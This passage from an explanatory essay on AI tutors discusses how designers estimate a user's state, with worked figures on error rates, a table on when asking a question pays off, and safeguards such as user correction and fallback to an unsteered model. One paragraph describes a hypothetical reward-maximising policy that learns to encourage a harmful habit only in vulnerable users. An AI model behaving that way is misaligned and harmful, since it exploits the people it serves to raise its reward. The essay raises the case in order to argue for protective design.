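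The simplest protection is to measure success in a way that doesn't depend on the estimated state. Ma and colleagues' final judge receives neither the simulated user's hidden state nor the value estimates. Macina and colleagues' test on a new problem is also independent of the state. Either measure can be flawed, but an error in the state doesn't directly raise the reward.

### The unlisted picture inside an end-to-end model

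End-to-end training doesn't avoid these failures. The plain language models tested by Chao and colleagues and by Tack and colleagues read the history instead of a fixed list of variables, but they still acted on outdated facts and on requests the user had abandoned. Any picture such a model forms of its user can also be wrong, and it is harder to inspect.

The advantage of end-to-end training is that no designer has to foresee what will matter. If a pupil writes, "Sorry, my brother keeps taking the laptop," an end-to-end tutor can infer that an interruption explains the silence of the last two turns. None of the layered tutor's 25 features covers this, so its policy may treat the pupil as bored. In the example of confused and bored pupils, a model that used such clues to cut its error rate from 20% to 10% would raise success from 74% to 79.5%. But the model doesn't output that error rate,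 so a team would have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

A policy with access to every detail can also target vulnerable users. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit gets a reward of +1 from the 2% of users who are vulnerable and −1 from everyone else. A policy that can't tell them apart gets 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average and learns to avoid the behaviour. A policy that can tell them apart learns to encourage the habit only in vulnerable users, so it gets the +1 and avoids the −1. Leaving a variable out of the state can therefore protect people, although the policy could still identify vulnerable users from a related feature, such as lack of confidence.

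### Safeguards

If the state keeps its uncertainty as a probability, the policy can work out whether a question is worth asking. The figures below again use the confused and bored pupils, on the assumption that a question reveals which kind the pupil is but takes one turn, which multiplies later success by a discount factor of 0.9.

| Probability that the pupil is confused | Best action now | Value of acting now | Value of asking first | Ask? |
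|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Refocus | 83.0 | 80.1 | No |
| 50% | Instruct | 60.0 | 76.5 | Yes |
| 80% | Instruct | 72.0 | 73.8 | Barely |
| 95% | Instruct | 78.0 | 72.5 | No |

Answers can also be wrong. A confused pupil may prefer to say they are bored. If 20% of answers were misleading, asking at even odds would be worth 0.9 × 74, or 66.6, which is still better than acting at once. At 80%, asking would no longer be worthwhile.

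**Users should be able to correct the state.** The research assistant MyScholarQA, described in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), lists the ways it plans to personalise a report and lets users edit each one or switch it off. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) describes a system that goes further, letting users decide after each action whether to share more data, correct the system's model of them or withhold information. People are good judges of their goals and usually of their moods. They are less reliable about their own knowledge, so if a student says "I do know the rule", a tutor should set a problem that tests it instead of just changing the estimate.

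**Falling back to the unsteered model.** When the state is very uncertain or unlike anything in the training records, the software can leave out the high-level action and let the generator reply from the conversation and a general prompt. If the unsteered model succeeds with 70% of the confused and bored pupils, steering is worthwhile only when the extractor's error rate is below 15/55, or about 27%. Falling back would have done little harm to Nam and colleagues' tutor on new problems, where it did no better than plain prompting. The unsteered model may give away answers, so it needs the same tests as the steered one.

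A team should compare the extractor's errors, the actions chosen and the users' outcomes across the groups it serves. With 100 independently labelled turns per group, an error rate has a standard error of three to five points, so the team can distinguish a 10% rate from 50% but not from 15%. The sample should include as many pupils as possible, because the same number of turns gives less information when they come from only a few. Even when error rates are equal, the same misreading can harm one group more than another. If a group does worse with the steered tutor than with the unsteered one, the team should fix or remove the variable responsible, even if that lowers the overall average.
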